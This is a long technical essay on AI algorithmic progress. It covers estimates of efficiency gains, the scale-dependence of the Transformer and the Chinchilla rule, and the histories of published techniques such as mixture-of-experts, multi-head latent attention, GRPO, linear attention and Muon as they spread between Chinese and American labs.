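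| Encoding each token's position by rotation instead of with fixed waves | 1.44 |
| Using the SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Changing how the learning rate falls during training | less than 1.05 |

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the move to the Transformer from its predecessor, predicts a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Replacing one part at a time can exaggerate how much that part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

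They took estimates from other research for three changes they could not easily test: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Including these estimates brought the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing gain appeared when the team compared models of different sizes. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters alongside LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. For each design they fitted a curve to the loss that training could remove:

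removable loss = *A* × *C*^(−α).

The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to

*C*^(0.093 / 0.067) ≈ *C*^1.39.

The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute (in proportion to *C*^0.39). In the experiments, it rose from 7.9 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower one. Removing the later refinements to the Transformer barely changed its exponent, so they were worth about the same at every size tested.

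The other gain that grew with scale came from a better split of compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The choice of rule matters little for small training runs but becomes more important as they get larger.

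Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer gave a gain of 352, switching to the Chinchilla rule gave 3.7, and everything else gave 2.6. Multiplied together, these make about 3,360. The team compares the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88.

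The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The earlier estimate of the total gain was about 6.5 times as large. Better data, untested inventions or errors in the extrapolation might explain the difference.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument, because the largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters and the team applied the results to runs that used tens of thousands of times more compute than the experiments. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changes the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. The two ideas account for most of the gain throughout that range. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which few researchers have studied at scale.

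Experiments in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also support the general pattern. In a language model of about 165 million parameters, three refinements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson's team used earlier research to estimate that the Transformer gave a gain of 10 to 50 times for large models. They measured loss rather than performance on useful tasks, and did not test any method at several scales.

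### Published ideas inside the compute term

The results of Gundlach and colleagues limit what we can infer about publication from the regression. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in March 2022, both before the regression's data begin in October 2022. The period effect measures only improvements after the first period, so it cannot include the benefit of an architecture that developers already used. Developers could therefore depend very heavily on earlier publications even if the estimated effect of shared progress is small.

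Some of the progress credited to compute also depended on shared ideas. Labs got so much from their chips partly because Google had published the Transformer, a design that used them well. By the exponents above, 5,000 times as much compute cuts a Transformer's removable loss by about 55% and an LSTM's by about 43%. An LSTM would need roughly 140,000 times as much compute to match the Transformer's improvement. This illustration extrapolates far from results on tiny models, but it shows why credit can't simply be divided between compute and ideas.

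That does not prove that progress depended on publication, because other labs might have found the same ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a good reason to expect this. A method whose advantage grows with compute becomes easier to notice as training runs grow. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a poor version of it might perform as well as an LSTM trained with 100 times the compute. On this argument, publication mainly saved time and prevented duplicated research. The efficiency estimates do not measure how much time it saved.

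Publication can also spread mistakes. The scaling rule published in 2020 led developers who followed it to make their models too large for their data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post that draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that the correction took two years because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows how many developers followed the old rule.

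The two ideas also came from companies with access to large amounts of compute. An idea that helps most at scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, so a university group could miss its value or fail to persuade others of it. The record from 2012 to 2023 supports the claim that frontier progress depends on published ideas, but it is weaker evidence that researchers outside the large companies will supply the next ones.

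### The role of data

Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold estimate, agrees in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that gains which grow with scale probably explain much of what his method measured. The method assumed that every lab was equally efficient at a given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated rate of improvement by as much as a factor of nine. Ho mainly criticizes Gundlach and colleagues for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude and not testing improvements in data.

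Data may account for much of the gain in newer models. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that developers have replaced raw web text with carefully selected and often artificially generated text that teaches the skills they want. An older model may know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but developers don't test for that knowledge. As evidence of the effort that goes into data, Millidge cites the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI labs.

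Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with openly published training recipes, from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and openly available collections of text, all from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and measured how well each did on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best data gave a gain of 12 over the 2019 data, while the best recipe gave a gain of 3.7. Changing both multiplied efficiency by about 1.57 each year, or roughly fifteenfold over six years.

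Anyone could obtain every recipe and text collection in the experiment, so public work alone produced a large gain, even at a small scale. The comparison between data and recipes may not hold at the frontier, though. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can learn from more text of mixed quality. They also stress that many improvements to models, such as those that keep training stable, let developers use more compute. Measuring efficiency at a fixed compute budget leaves out that benefit.

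### Newer methods and faster estimates

Both MIT studies miss important recent methods. Gundlach and colleagues stop in 2023, and Mertens and colleagues leave out reasoning models. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that the ablations cover six inventions when the field has produced more than forty. They listed techniques from the published reports on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, including a newer optimiser thought to double efficiency by itself. Gundlach replied that these are important but fall outside the period the paper covers.

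Gundlach and colleagues may have undervalued at least one of the older inventions. They counted mixture-of-experts models as a fixed gain of 2, but Forethought cites two later papers that estimate gains of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both papers the gain increases with compute. The estimates differ in size, but they suggest that more than two inventions become more valuable with scale.

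Estimated rates of progress for recent models are also much higher than the older estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any developer needed to reach a given level of capability. For models from 2023 to 2025, this fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability. According to Ho's summary, its main method gives an estimate of about a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed, with wide uncertainty.

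| Estimate | Basis | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | About 3× a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2012–2023 | About 2.1× a year |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025; shared progress only | 7.5× in total, or roughly 3.5× a year |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments with public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | About 1.6× a year |
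| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined scores on many tests | About 6× a year |
| MIRI | Least compute needed to match a capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× a year |
| Epoch AI | Ho's overall guess, including post-training | About 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2–50× |

These figures measure different things. Estimates based on falling loss on ordinary text leave out the gains from training a model to reason, which Ho and a colleague estimated to be equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute on some tests. Estimates that track the cheapest model at each level of capability measure how quickly others can catch up, and distillation can make them very high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) used published estimates of this kind and found that they still differed by an order of magnitude.

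An annual rate also does not measure how many new ideas appeared that year, because a field could record rapid progress for years after one publication without anyone inventing anything else. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as developers train larger ones, but stays at a factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers.

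None of these estimates separates public from private gains, but a comparison from the same forum discussion suggests that private resources can be valuable. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two later open-weight model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to match them on a test of common sense, even though their developers could read DeepMind's published account of Gopher. The commenter who made the comparison found nothing in the published method that would obviously explain the difference. The post's author suggested data as one explanation. Gopher's training collection included 2.1 terabytes of text from books, about twenty times as much book text as the public collection used to train the other two. Private know-how could also have contributed.

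## How published techniques moved from lab to lab

The history of a single technique can show the effect of publication more clearly than estimates of average efficiency, because labs that publish usually name the work they build on. Four techniques have long published histories: mixture-of-experts layers, multi-head latent attention, the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and linear attention. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, uses at least three of them.

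The evidence for these links varies in strength. A citation shows that the later developers knew of the earlier work. An unusual component name that reappears in another company's model is nearly as strong evidence. If two designs are only similar, the later lab may have taken the idea from someone else or developed it independently.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a Transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward networks then process each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the model's weights, and in an ordinary "dense" model every token uses all of those weights. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token.

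In 1991, four university researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published the idea of dividing work among expert networks. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (January 2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues turned it into a layer that a language model could use at every word. Six of the seven authors, including Hinton, worked at Google Brain, and the seventh was at Jagiellonian University in Poland. The Transformer did not exist yet, so they put the layer between two LSTM layers.

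For an input *x*, the layer computes

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i* and gᵢ is its weight. A small gating network gives every expert a score. The layer keeps the *k* highest scores, converts them into weights that sum to 1, and sets all the other weights to zero, so it never has to run the other experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and *k* is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

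A model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so if only the parameters in use are counted, each training token takes about 222 billion operations. A dense model of the same total size, which uses all its parameters on every token, would need about 4,000 billion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller figure of 250 billion for DeepSeek-V3, about a tenth of what Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B needs.

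The 2017 experiments had already shown a benefit at equal compute. Shazeer's team trained several models that each did about 8 million multiplications and additions per word. The model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than those without the extra experts. It also slightly beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the training data, using 6% of the computation.

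The Google team also had to solve two problems that later labs faced. First, chips work efficiently only on large batches, and splitting a batch among many experts leaves each with few tokens. If a layer runs *k* of *n* experts, a batch of *b* tokens gives each expert about *kb*/*n* of them. Kimi K3 runs 16 of 896 experts, so a batch of 10,000 tokens gives each expert about 179. The team pooled tokens from many machines to give each expert a full batch. Second, training favoured a few experts. Those that received more tokens early on improved faster, so the gating network chose them even more often. The team countered this with a penalty that grew as the experts' total weights became more unequal.

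Other labs later published their own remedies. DeepSeek-V3's training software replaces most of the penalty by slightly raising the scores of idle experts and lowering those of busy ones. Moonshot explains on its product site that in K3 it sets each expert's share of the tokens directly from the distribution of scores (Kimi, 2026).

Google researchers, Shazeer among them, kept developing the method. They presented GShard, a Transformer with MoE layers for translation, at a conference in 2021, and extended the approach to more than a trillion parameters with Switch Transformers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral described Mixtral, an open-weight model that uses two of eight experts for each token, in a paper that compares the design with GShard's. DeepSeek published its own variant, DeepSeekMoE, the same month. DeepSeekMoE divides the work among more, smaller experts and adds shared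 experts that process every token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses eight of 256 experts plus one shared expert for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) documents the link from Google to DeepSeek by citing both the 2017 paper and GShard.

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token. The share of experts that run for each token has fallen from 25% in Mixtral to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3 and 1.8% in K3.

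Some of the links between K3 and other labs' work rest on weaker evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists two shared experts in K3, as in DeepSeek's design, but the similarity alone does not prove that Moonshot took the idea from DeepSeek. K3 also compresses the data that each expert processes. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka considers this essentially the same as the LatentMoE in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moonshot also uses Nvidia's name for the technique, so the Chinese company probably borrowed it from the American one.

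The similarity between Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 is even weaker evidence of where Meta got its design. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, describes mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers in both models, but Meta could have followed any of several designs published before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

The basic method was published in 2017, seven years before Mixtral. Part of the reason for the delay, as Shazeer and colleagues had noted, is that extra capacity matters most for very large data sets and MoE layers need many well-connected machines to run efficiently. Few organisations had both the data and the machines in 2017, so most labs could not benefit from the method until long after it was published.

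### Multi-head latent attention

When a language model generates text, it computes each new token using all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which it compares with the new token's query, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. A model has many attention heads, which process different information in parallel, and normally each head has its own keys and values. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token, and in long conversations reading it from memory takes more time than the arithmetic.

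Google researchers had published two ways to shrink the cache. In multi-query attention (2019), all heads share one set of keys and values, and in grouped-query attention (2023), each group of heads shares a set. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that neither performs as well as ordinary attention. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its DeepSeek-V2 model in May 2024 to save more memory without that loss.

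MLA compresses what it stores. For a token whose internal representation is *h*, it computes

c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c,

where *c* is a short list of numbers, called the latent, and the *W*s are matrices that the model learns in training. The system stores only *c*. It does not even have to rebuild the full keys and values at each step, because engineers can merge W₂ and W₃ into the neighbouring matrices. Position needs separate treatment. The usual method rotates each key by an amount that depends on where the token stands, and this would prevent the merging. DeepSeek therefore adds one small extra key, which carries the position and serves all heads.

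The dimensions in DeepSeek's reports show how much memory this saves. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, and each key or value has 128 numbers. For one token in one layer:

- ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers;
- MLA stores 512 for the latent and 64 for the position key, or 576.

MLA cuts the cache by a factor of 57. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, each token's cache takes about 70 kilobytes instead of 4 megabytes. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 400. For comparison, a single Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

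The comparison with grouped-query attention is fairer because competing models already used it. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, 3.6 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Zhao and colleagues report that the whole Llama model stores about 516 kilobytes per token, seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3, partly because Llama has 126 layers.

McCormick (2025) calculates that MLA needs four times as many operations as standard attention. It still generates text faster, because the chip spends much less time reading from memory.

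DeepSeek introduced MLA in a paper on a model with 236 billion parameters, so the method was used in a large model from the start. Moonshot had adopted it by October 2025 at the latest, 17 months after publication. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues name MLA as one of the two kinds of attention in Moonshot's experimental model. Moonshot's K3 has 24 MLA layers, each with an added gate that controls how much of its output passes on. According to SuanNi in *How GLM‑5 Breaks New Ground with Sparse Attention and Asynchronous RL*, another Chinese company, Z.ai, built its GLM-5 on MLA. The sources name MLA in both cases, so the link doesn't have to be inferred from similar designs.

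### GRPO

Reinforcement learning needs a standard for judging a model's answers, because a reward of 0.6 may be good on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward, and compares each answer with that prediction. For language models, the critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token, while the reward normally comes only at the end.

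In February 2024 Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, showed how to do without the critic. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average reward as the standard. Answer *i*, with reward rᵢ, gets an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and only the first answer is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is

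√((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) ≈ 0.433.

The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) Training then makes every token of the right answer more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

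GRPO keeps PPO's protection against changing the model too much at once. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The method maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The clip function holds ρ within the given limits. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good answer brings no further benefit once its probability has risen by 20%.

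Shao's team tested GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 mathematics questions and 64 answers to each. The model's score on competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, and on school-level word problems from 82.9% to 88.2%. These gains came from reinforcement learning as a whole, so they don't show how much dropping the critic contributed. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO is attractive in practice because the system has to hold two copies of the model instead of three. However, users of GRPO often sample many more answers per question. The formula also gives rare successes a very large weight, so that one right answer out of 64 gets an advantage of 7.9.

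Everyone who wrote *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, worked at DeepSeek, but the first three authors were interns from Tsinghua University and Peking University. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which cites the paper, the company had already used GRPO for DeepSeek-V2. That model came out three months after the paper and was more than thirty times as large as the model in the paper's experiments. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025.

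GRPO was in use in the United States within about a year of the paper. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, describes SWE-RL, a project in which researchers at Meta and their collaborators used GRPO to train a model to fix software bugs. They scored the model's proposed fixes by comparing them with the real ones, and the trained model solved 41.0% of the problems on a standard test. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (January 2026), on teaching language models to play Go, called GRPO "widely used" and credited DeepSeekMath. The idea had gone from OpenAI to DeepSeek and then, in altered form, to Meta, and a paper documented each step.

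### Linear attention

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. MLA makes the cache smaller, but it still grows with the text. Linear attention replaces the cache with a fixed-size memory, so the work per token stays the same however long the text is.

The memory of each head is a matrix *S*. For every token, the model writes a value *v* into the matrix under a key *k*, and it reads from the matrix with a query. The simplest version only adds. If the memory holds 3 under some key and a later token writes 5 under the same key, a query for that key then returns 8. The delta rule corrects this by writing only the difference between the new value and what is already there. It adds β × (5 − 3), where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the memory ends up holding 5, and if β is 0.5, it holds 4. A further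 number, the gate α, shrinks the old contents a little first, so that the model can forget. Together these give

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − v̂ₜ)ᵀ,

where v̂ₜ is the value that the shrunken memory αₜSₜ₋₁ returns for the key kₜ.

University researchers developed most of this work. Academic groups had published forms of linear attention by 2020. In December 2023 Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao of Princeton published Mamba, a design from a related line of research whose memory fades faster or slower depending on the input. In 2024 Songlin Yang of MIT, Yu Zhang and three colleagues found a way to train models that use the delta rule on many tokens at once, which they need to run fast on modern chips. In December 2024 Yang and two researchers at Nvidia combined the delta rule with a gate like Mamba's to create Gated DeltaNet. Yang and Zhang also maintained a public library of fast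 code for such methods. *FlyWheel* (2026), a paper on attention software for Google's chips, cites the library.

Moonshot published its version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), in *Kimi Linear* on 30 October 2025. *Kimi Linear* describes KDA as an extension of Gated DeltaNet. KDA has a separate gate for each row of the memory matrix instead of one for the whole matrix, so some of the contents can fade while others last. The paper's first author is the same Yu Zhang, and Songlin Yang is also an author. Moonshot therefore had help from people who had developed the method, in addition to their published papers.

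A fixed-size memory has to lose detail. codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that each KDA head keeps one matrix of 128 × 128 numbers. An ordinary head of that width stores 256 numbers per token, so the matrix is the size of an ordinary cache for just 64 tokens, but it has to cover texts of up to a million tokens. Developers therefore mix the two kinds of layer. Moonshot's team compared several mixtures at equal compute and found that three KDA layers for each MLA layer worked best. This saves up to 75% of the cache, because three quarters of the layers no longer have one. For texts of a million tokens, the model could generate up to six times as fast.

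The team also trained a model with full MLA using the same recipe, and the hybrid beat it on every task they reported. This is better evidence than a comparison between two companies' products, though the inventors ran the test themselves, on a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Moonshot released the trained model and the code for running KDA efficiently.

Alibaba had already combined Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention in Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from September 2025, nine months after the Gated DeltaNet paper. *Does the Mixer Matter* (2026) describes the model's layout as three linear layers to one attention layer, the same ratio Moonshot settled on a month after Qwen3-Next. American developers took up this research too. In the July 2026 essay for Interconnects, Lambert wrote that the Allen Institute had used Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid. Nvidia's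 recent Nemotron models are also hybrids, but Lambert placed them closer to Mamba, even though two of Gated DeltaNet's three authors worked at Nvidia.

Moonshot released K3 nine months after *Kimi Linear*. K3 uses KDA in 69 of its 93 layers and MLA in the other 24. Raschka calls it "essentially a scaled-up production version" of the earlier model, about 58 times as large. Z.ai then adopted KDA for GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* counts 34 KDA layers and 11 layers that use DeepSeek's methods. Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes the model as the first open frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its deployment guide, *GLM 5.3 Flash*, identifies the linear attention as KDA.

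Universities have since taken up Moonshot's version, KDA. *Complex KDA* (2026), by researchers in Germany, Switzerland and elsewhere, analyses what KDA can and cannot compute and extends it. The researchers used German, Swiss and European Union funds and public supercomputers in four countries. *Does the Mixer Matter* tests a variant in tiny models, and neither project needed a frontier lab's chips.

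### Other techniques with short histories

Muon is an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights after each batch. The older AdamW sets the size of each weight's change separately, while Muon adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the change so that a few patterns don't dominate it. Keller Jordan and several collaborators published Muon in late 2024 as code and a blog post. By July 2025 Moonshot had used it to train Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion parameters. Muon made training unstable at that size, and *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a fix that limits how large certain attention scores can grow. The paper reports that training on 15.5 trillion tokens then ran without any sudden jumps in the loss. Moonshot applied Muon to each attention head separately for K3, and Z.ai used its own modification, Muon Split, for GLM-5.

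DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek introduced in September 2025, keeps the cache but reads only part of it. A small learned component, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens, and the attention layer uses only those with the highest scores. Z.ai adopted DSA for GLM-5 about five months later. Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November 2026. Raschka reports that this model keeps K3's 69 KDA layers and uses DSA in the other 24. For each new token, those 24 layers use at most 2,048 earlier tokens, or about 0.2% of a million-token text.

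DeepSeek also took ideas from American companies in this period. DeepSeek-V3 is trained to predict several tokens ahead, which lets the finished model draft extra tokens with little compute and check them in parallel. Zhao and colleagues write that the idea was "inspired by" a paper that Meta researchers had published eight months before DeepSeek-V3 appeared.

### How long adoption took

The table gives the time from a technique's first publication to the release of a later model that used it. The models are well documented but were not always the first to use the technique.

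| Technique | First published | Later model | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layer | Google and Jagiellonian University, January 2017 | Mixtral (Mistral, 47 billion parameters) | 7 years | Citation |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | As above | DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 7 years 11 months | Citation |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 (236 billion) | None | Same lab and paper |
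| Multi-head latent attention | As above | Kimi Linear (Moonshot, 48 billion) | 17 months at most | Same name |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 (236 billion) | 3 months | Same lab |
| GRPO | As above | SWE-RL (Meta, 70 billion) | About 12 months | Same name |
| Gated DeltaNet | MIT and Nvidia, December 2024 | Qwen3-Next (Alibaba, 80 billion) | 9 months | Same name |
| Gated DeltaNet | As above | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2.8 trillion), through KDA | 19 months | Stated by the developers |
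| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, October 2025 | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 9 months | Same lab |
| Kimi Delta Attention | As above | GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai, 320 billion) | About 9–13 months | Same name |
| Muon | Jordan and collaborators, late 2024 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 1 trillion) | 7–9 months | Stated by the developers |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | GLM-5 (Z.ai, 744 billion) | About 5 months | Same name |
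| Multi-token prediction | Meta, April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 8 months | Citation |

Other labs released models using the techniques from 2024 and 2025 within about 5 to 17 months. They acted sooner than these figures suggest, because a large model takes months to prepare and train. A developer that releases one nine months after a paper must have chosen the method well before then. The mixture-of-experts layer took far longer to spread, but in 2017 hardly anyone was training models large enough to need it, whereas by 2025 many companies had models to which they could add a new component. The difference therefore does not mean that labs now read papers more quickly.

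Released code probably helped too. Moonshot published its KDA code with the paper and contributed to the software that others use to run models, so an outside lab that wants to try the method can start from a working version.

### Direction and the part of universities

Chinese and American labs built on each other's published techniques. DeepSeek used Google's mixture-of-experts work, Meta's multi-token prediction and OpenAI's PPO, and Meta's researchers later used DeepSeek's GRPO. Because each lab also changed the techniques it borrowed, the results are hard to credit to one country.

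Chinese companies borrow especially heavily from one another. GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot's KDA, DeepSeek's two kinds of attention, and DeepSeek's method for carrying information from layer to layer. Moonshot in turn uses DeepSeek's MLA and DSA. These examples support Lambert's observation that Chinese labs build directly on one another's innovations. They don't show that Chinese labs do so faster than American labs, because the leading American companies disclose too little about their models for a comparison.

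Universities contributed most to linear attention, where Lambert credits academia with much of the progress. They had almost no part in MLA, which addressed a problem faced by companies that serve long conversations to many users. GRPO came from a company that had brought in students as interns. Moonshot, not the academic groups, showed that linear attention works at scale, first in a model with 48 billion parameters and then in one with 2.8 trillion. This suggests that small groups can contribute ideas whose value appears only at scale, as long as a company with enough chips takes up their work.

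It is harder to say whether the papers or the people mattered more. Zhang and Yang helped invent the delta-rule methods and then helped Moonshot improve them, so the company might have learned the methods even if nothing had been published. Alibaba's and Z.ai's use of the same family of methods is better evidence that open publication mattered, although staff and students move between those companies as well.

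The histories also provide little evidence of how much each technique improved the models. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, released a year earlier. That figure combines the effects of KDA, the sparser experts, a new way of connecting layers, and "refined training and data recipes". Outsiders can adopt the architecture from the weights and the report, but they cannot tell from the combined figure how much of the gain they would get without Moonshot's data.

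All these techniques succeeded, which makes publication look more productive than it is. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites several earlier attempts to make attention more efficient, including Reformer, Linformer and cosFormer. None of them became standard in large language models. A fair estimate of what a typical paper adds should include these and the many other techniques that nobody adopted.

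The more serious gap in the record is unpublished techniques. They have no first paper or citations, and if a lab also keeps its weights private, outsiders cannot look for them in the model. The table lists publication dates, so a closed lab may have used some of these methods earlier without telling anyone. The record shows that the strongest open-weight models depend heavily on published work. It cannot be used to estimate how much of all progress came from published work, because the table would be the same if closed labs held ten more methods as valuable as the mixture-of-experts layer.

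## What closed labs take from open research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the methods behind their leading models, and they have no duty to disclose which published ideas they use. Outsiders therefore have to infer how much these labs use open research.

The evidence linking closed models to open research varies in strength. The link is certain when a company builds a product on another lab's released weights. It is nearly as certain when a mostly closed lab releases an open-weight model, since anyone can inspect the design and the developer usually names its sources. Statements by leaders and staff can reveal what happened inside a lab, but they are often vague, and the speakers have interests of their own. Shared software, shared tests and hiring from universities are weaker evidence because they show contact with open research but not which ideas a lab took from it.

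### A closed product built on open weights

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Composer 2 itself is closed, and customers can use it only through Cursor. Starting from Kimi K2.5 saved Cursor the cost of pretraining a large model, so it could spend its money on further training for programming.

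This is weak evidence about the frontier, because a lab that already has the strongest model would gain little by starting again from a weaker one. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google depend on open research, they probably depend more on its ideas than on its weights.

### The parts of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company cites earlier work for almost every part of the design:

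| Part of gpt-oss | Cited work first appeared | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Google |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | 2017–2022 | Google and collaborators |
| Simplified normalisation (RMSNorm) | 2019 | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich |
| Normalising before each block | 2019–2020 | OpenAI; Microsoft and Chinese institutions |
| Alternating short-range and full attention | 2019 | OpenAI |
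| Sharing keys and values among heads | 2019–2023 | Google |
| SwiGLU activation function | 2020 | Google |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen |
| Faster attention code (FlashAttention) | 2022 | Stanford and the University at Buffalo |
| Extending the model to longer texts (YaRN) | 2023 | Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva |
| Letting a head attend to nothing | 2023 | A blog post by Evan Miller; MIT, Meta and others |
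| Storing weights in about four bits (MXFP4) | 2023 | Open Compute Project, an industry group |

Most of these ideas came from outside OpenAI, and Google supplied more of them than anyone else. Noam Shazeer wrote or co-wrote five of the 35 works the card cites while working at Google. OpenAI also made its own changes, including a version of SwiGLU that it calls unconventional.

Rotary position encoding is a documented case of a mostly closed American lab, OpenAI, using a method that a Chinese company published. The method had been standard in open models for years by then, so OpenAI could have learned of it from many places. OpenAI's 35 references include nothing by DeepSeek, although it had published its main efficiency methods by the end of 2024.

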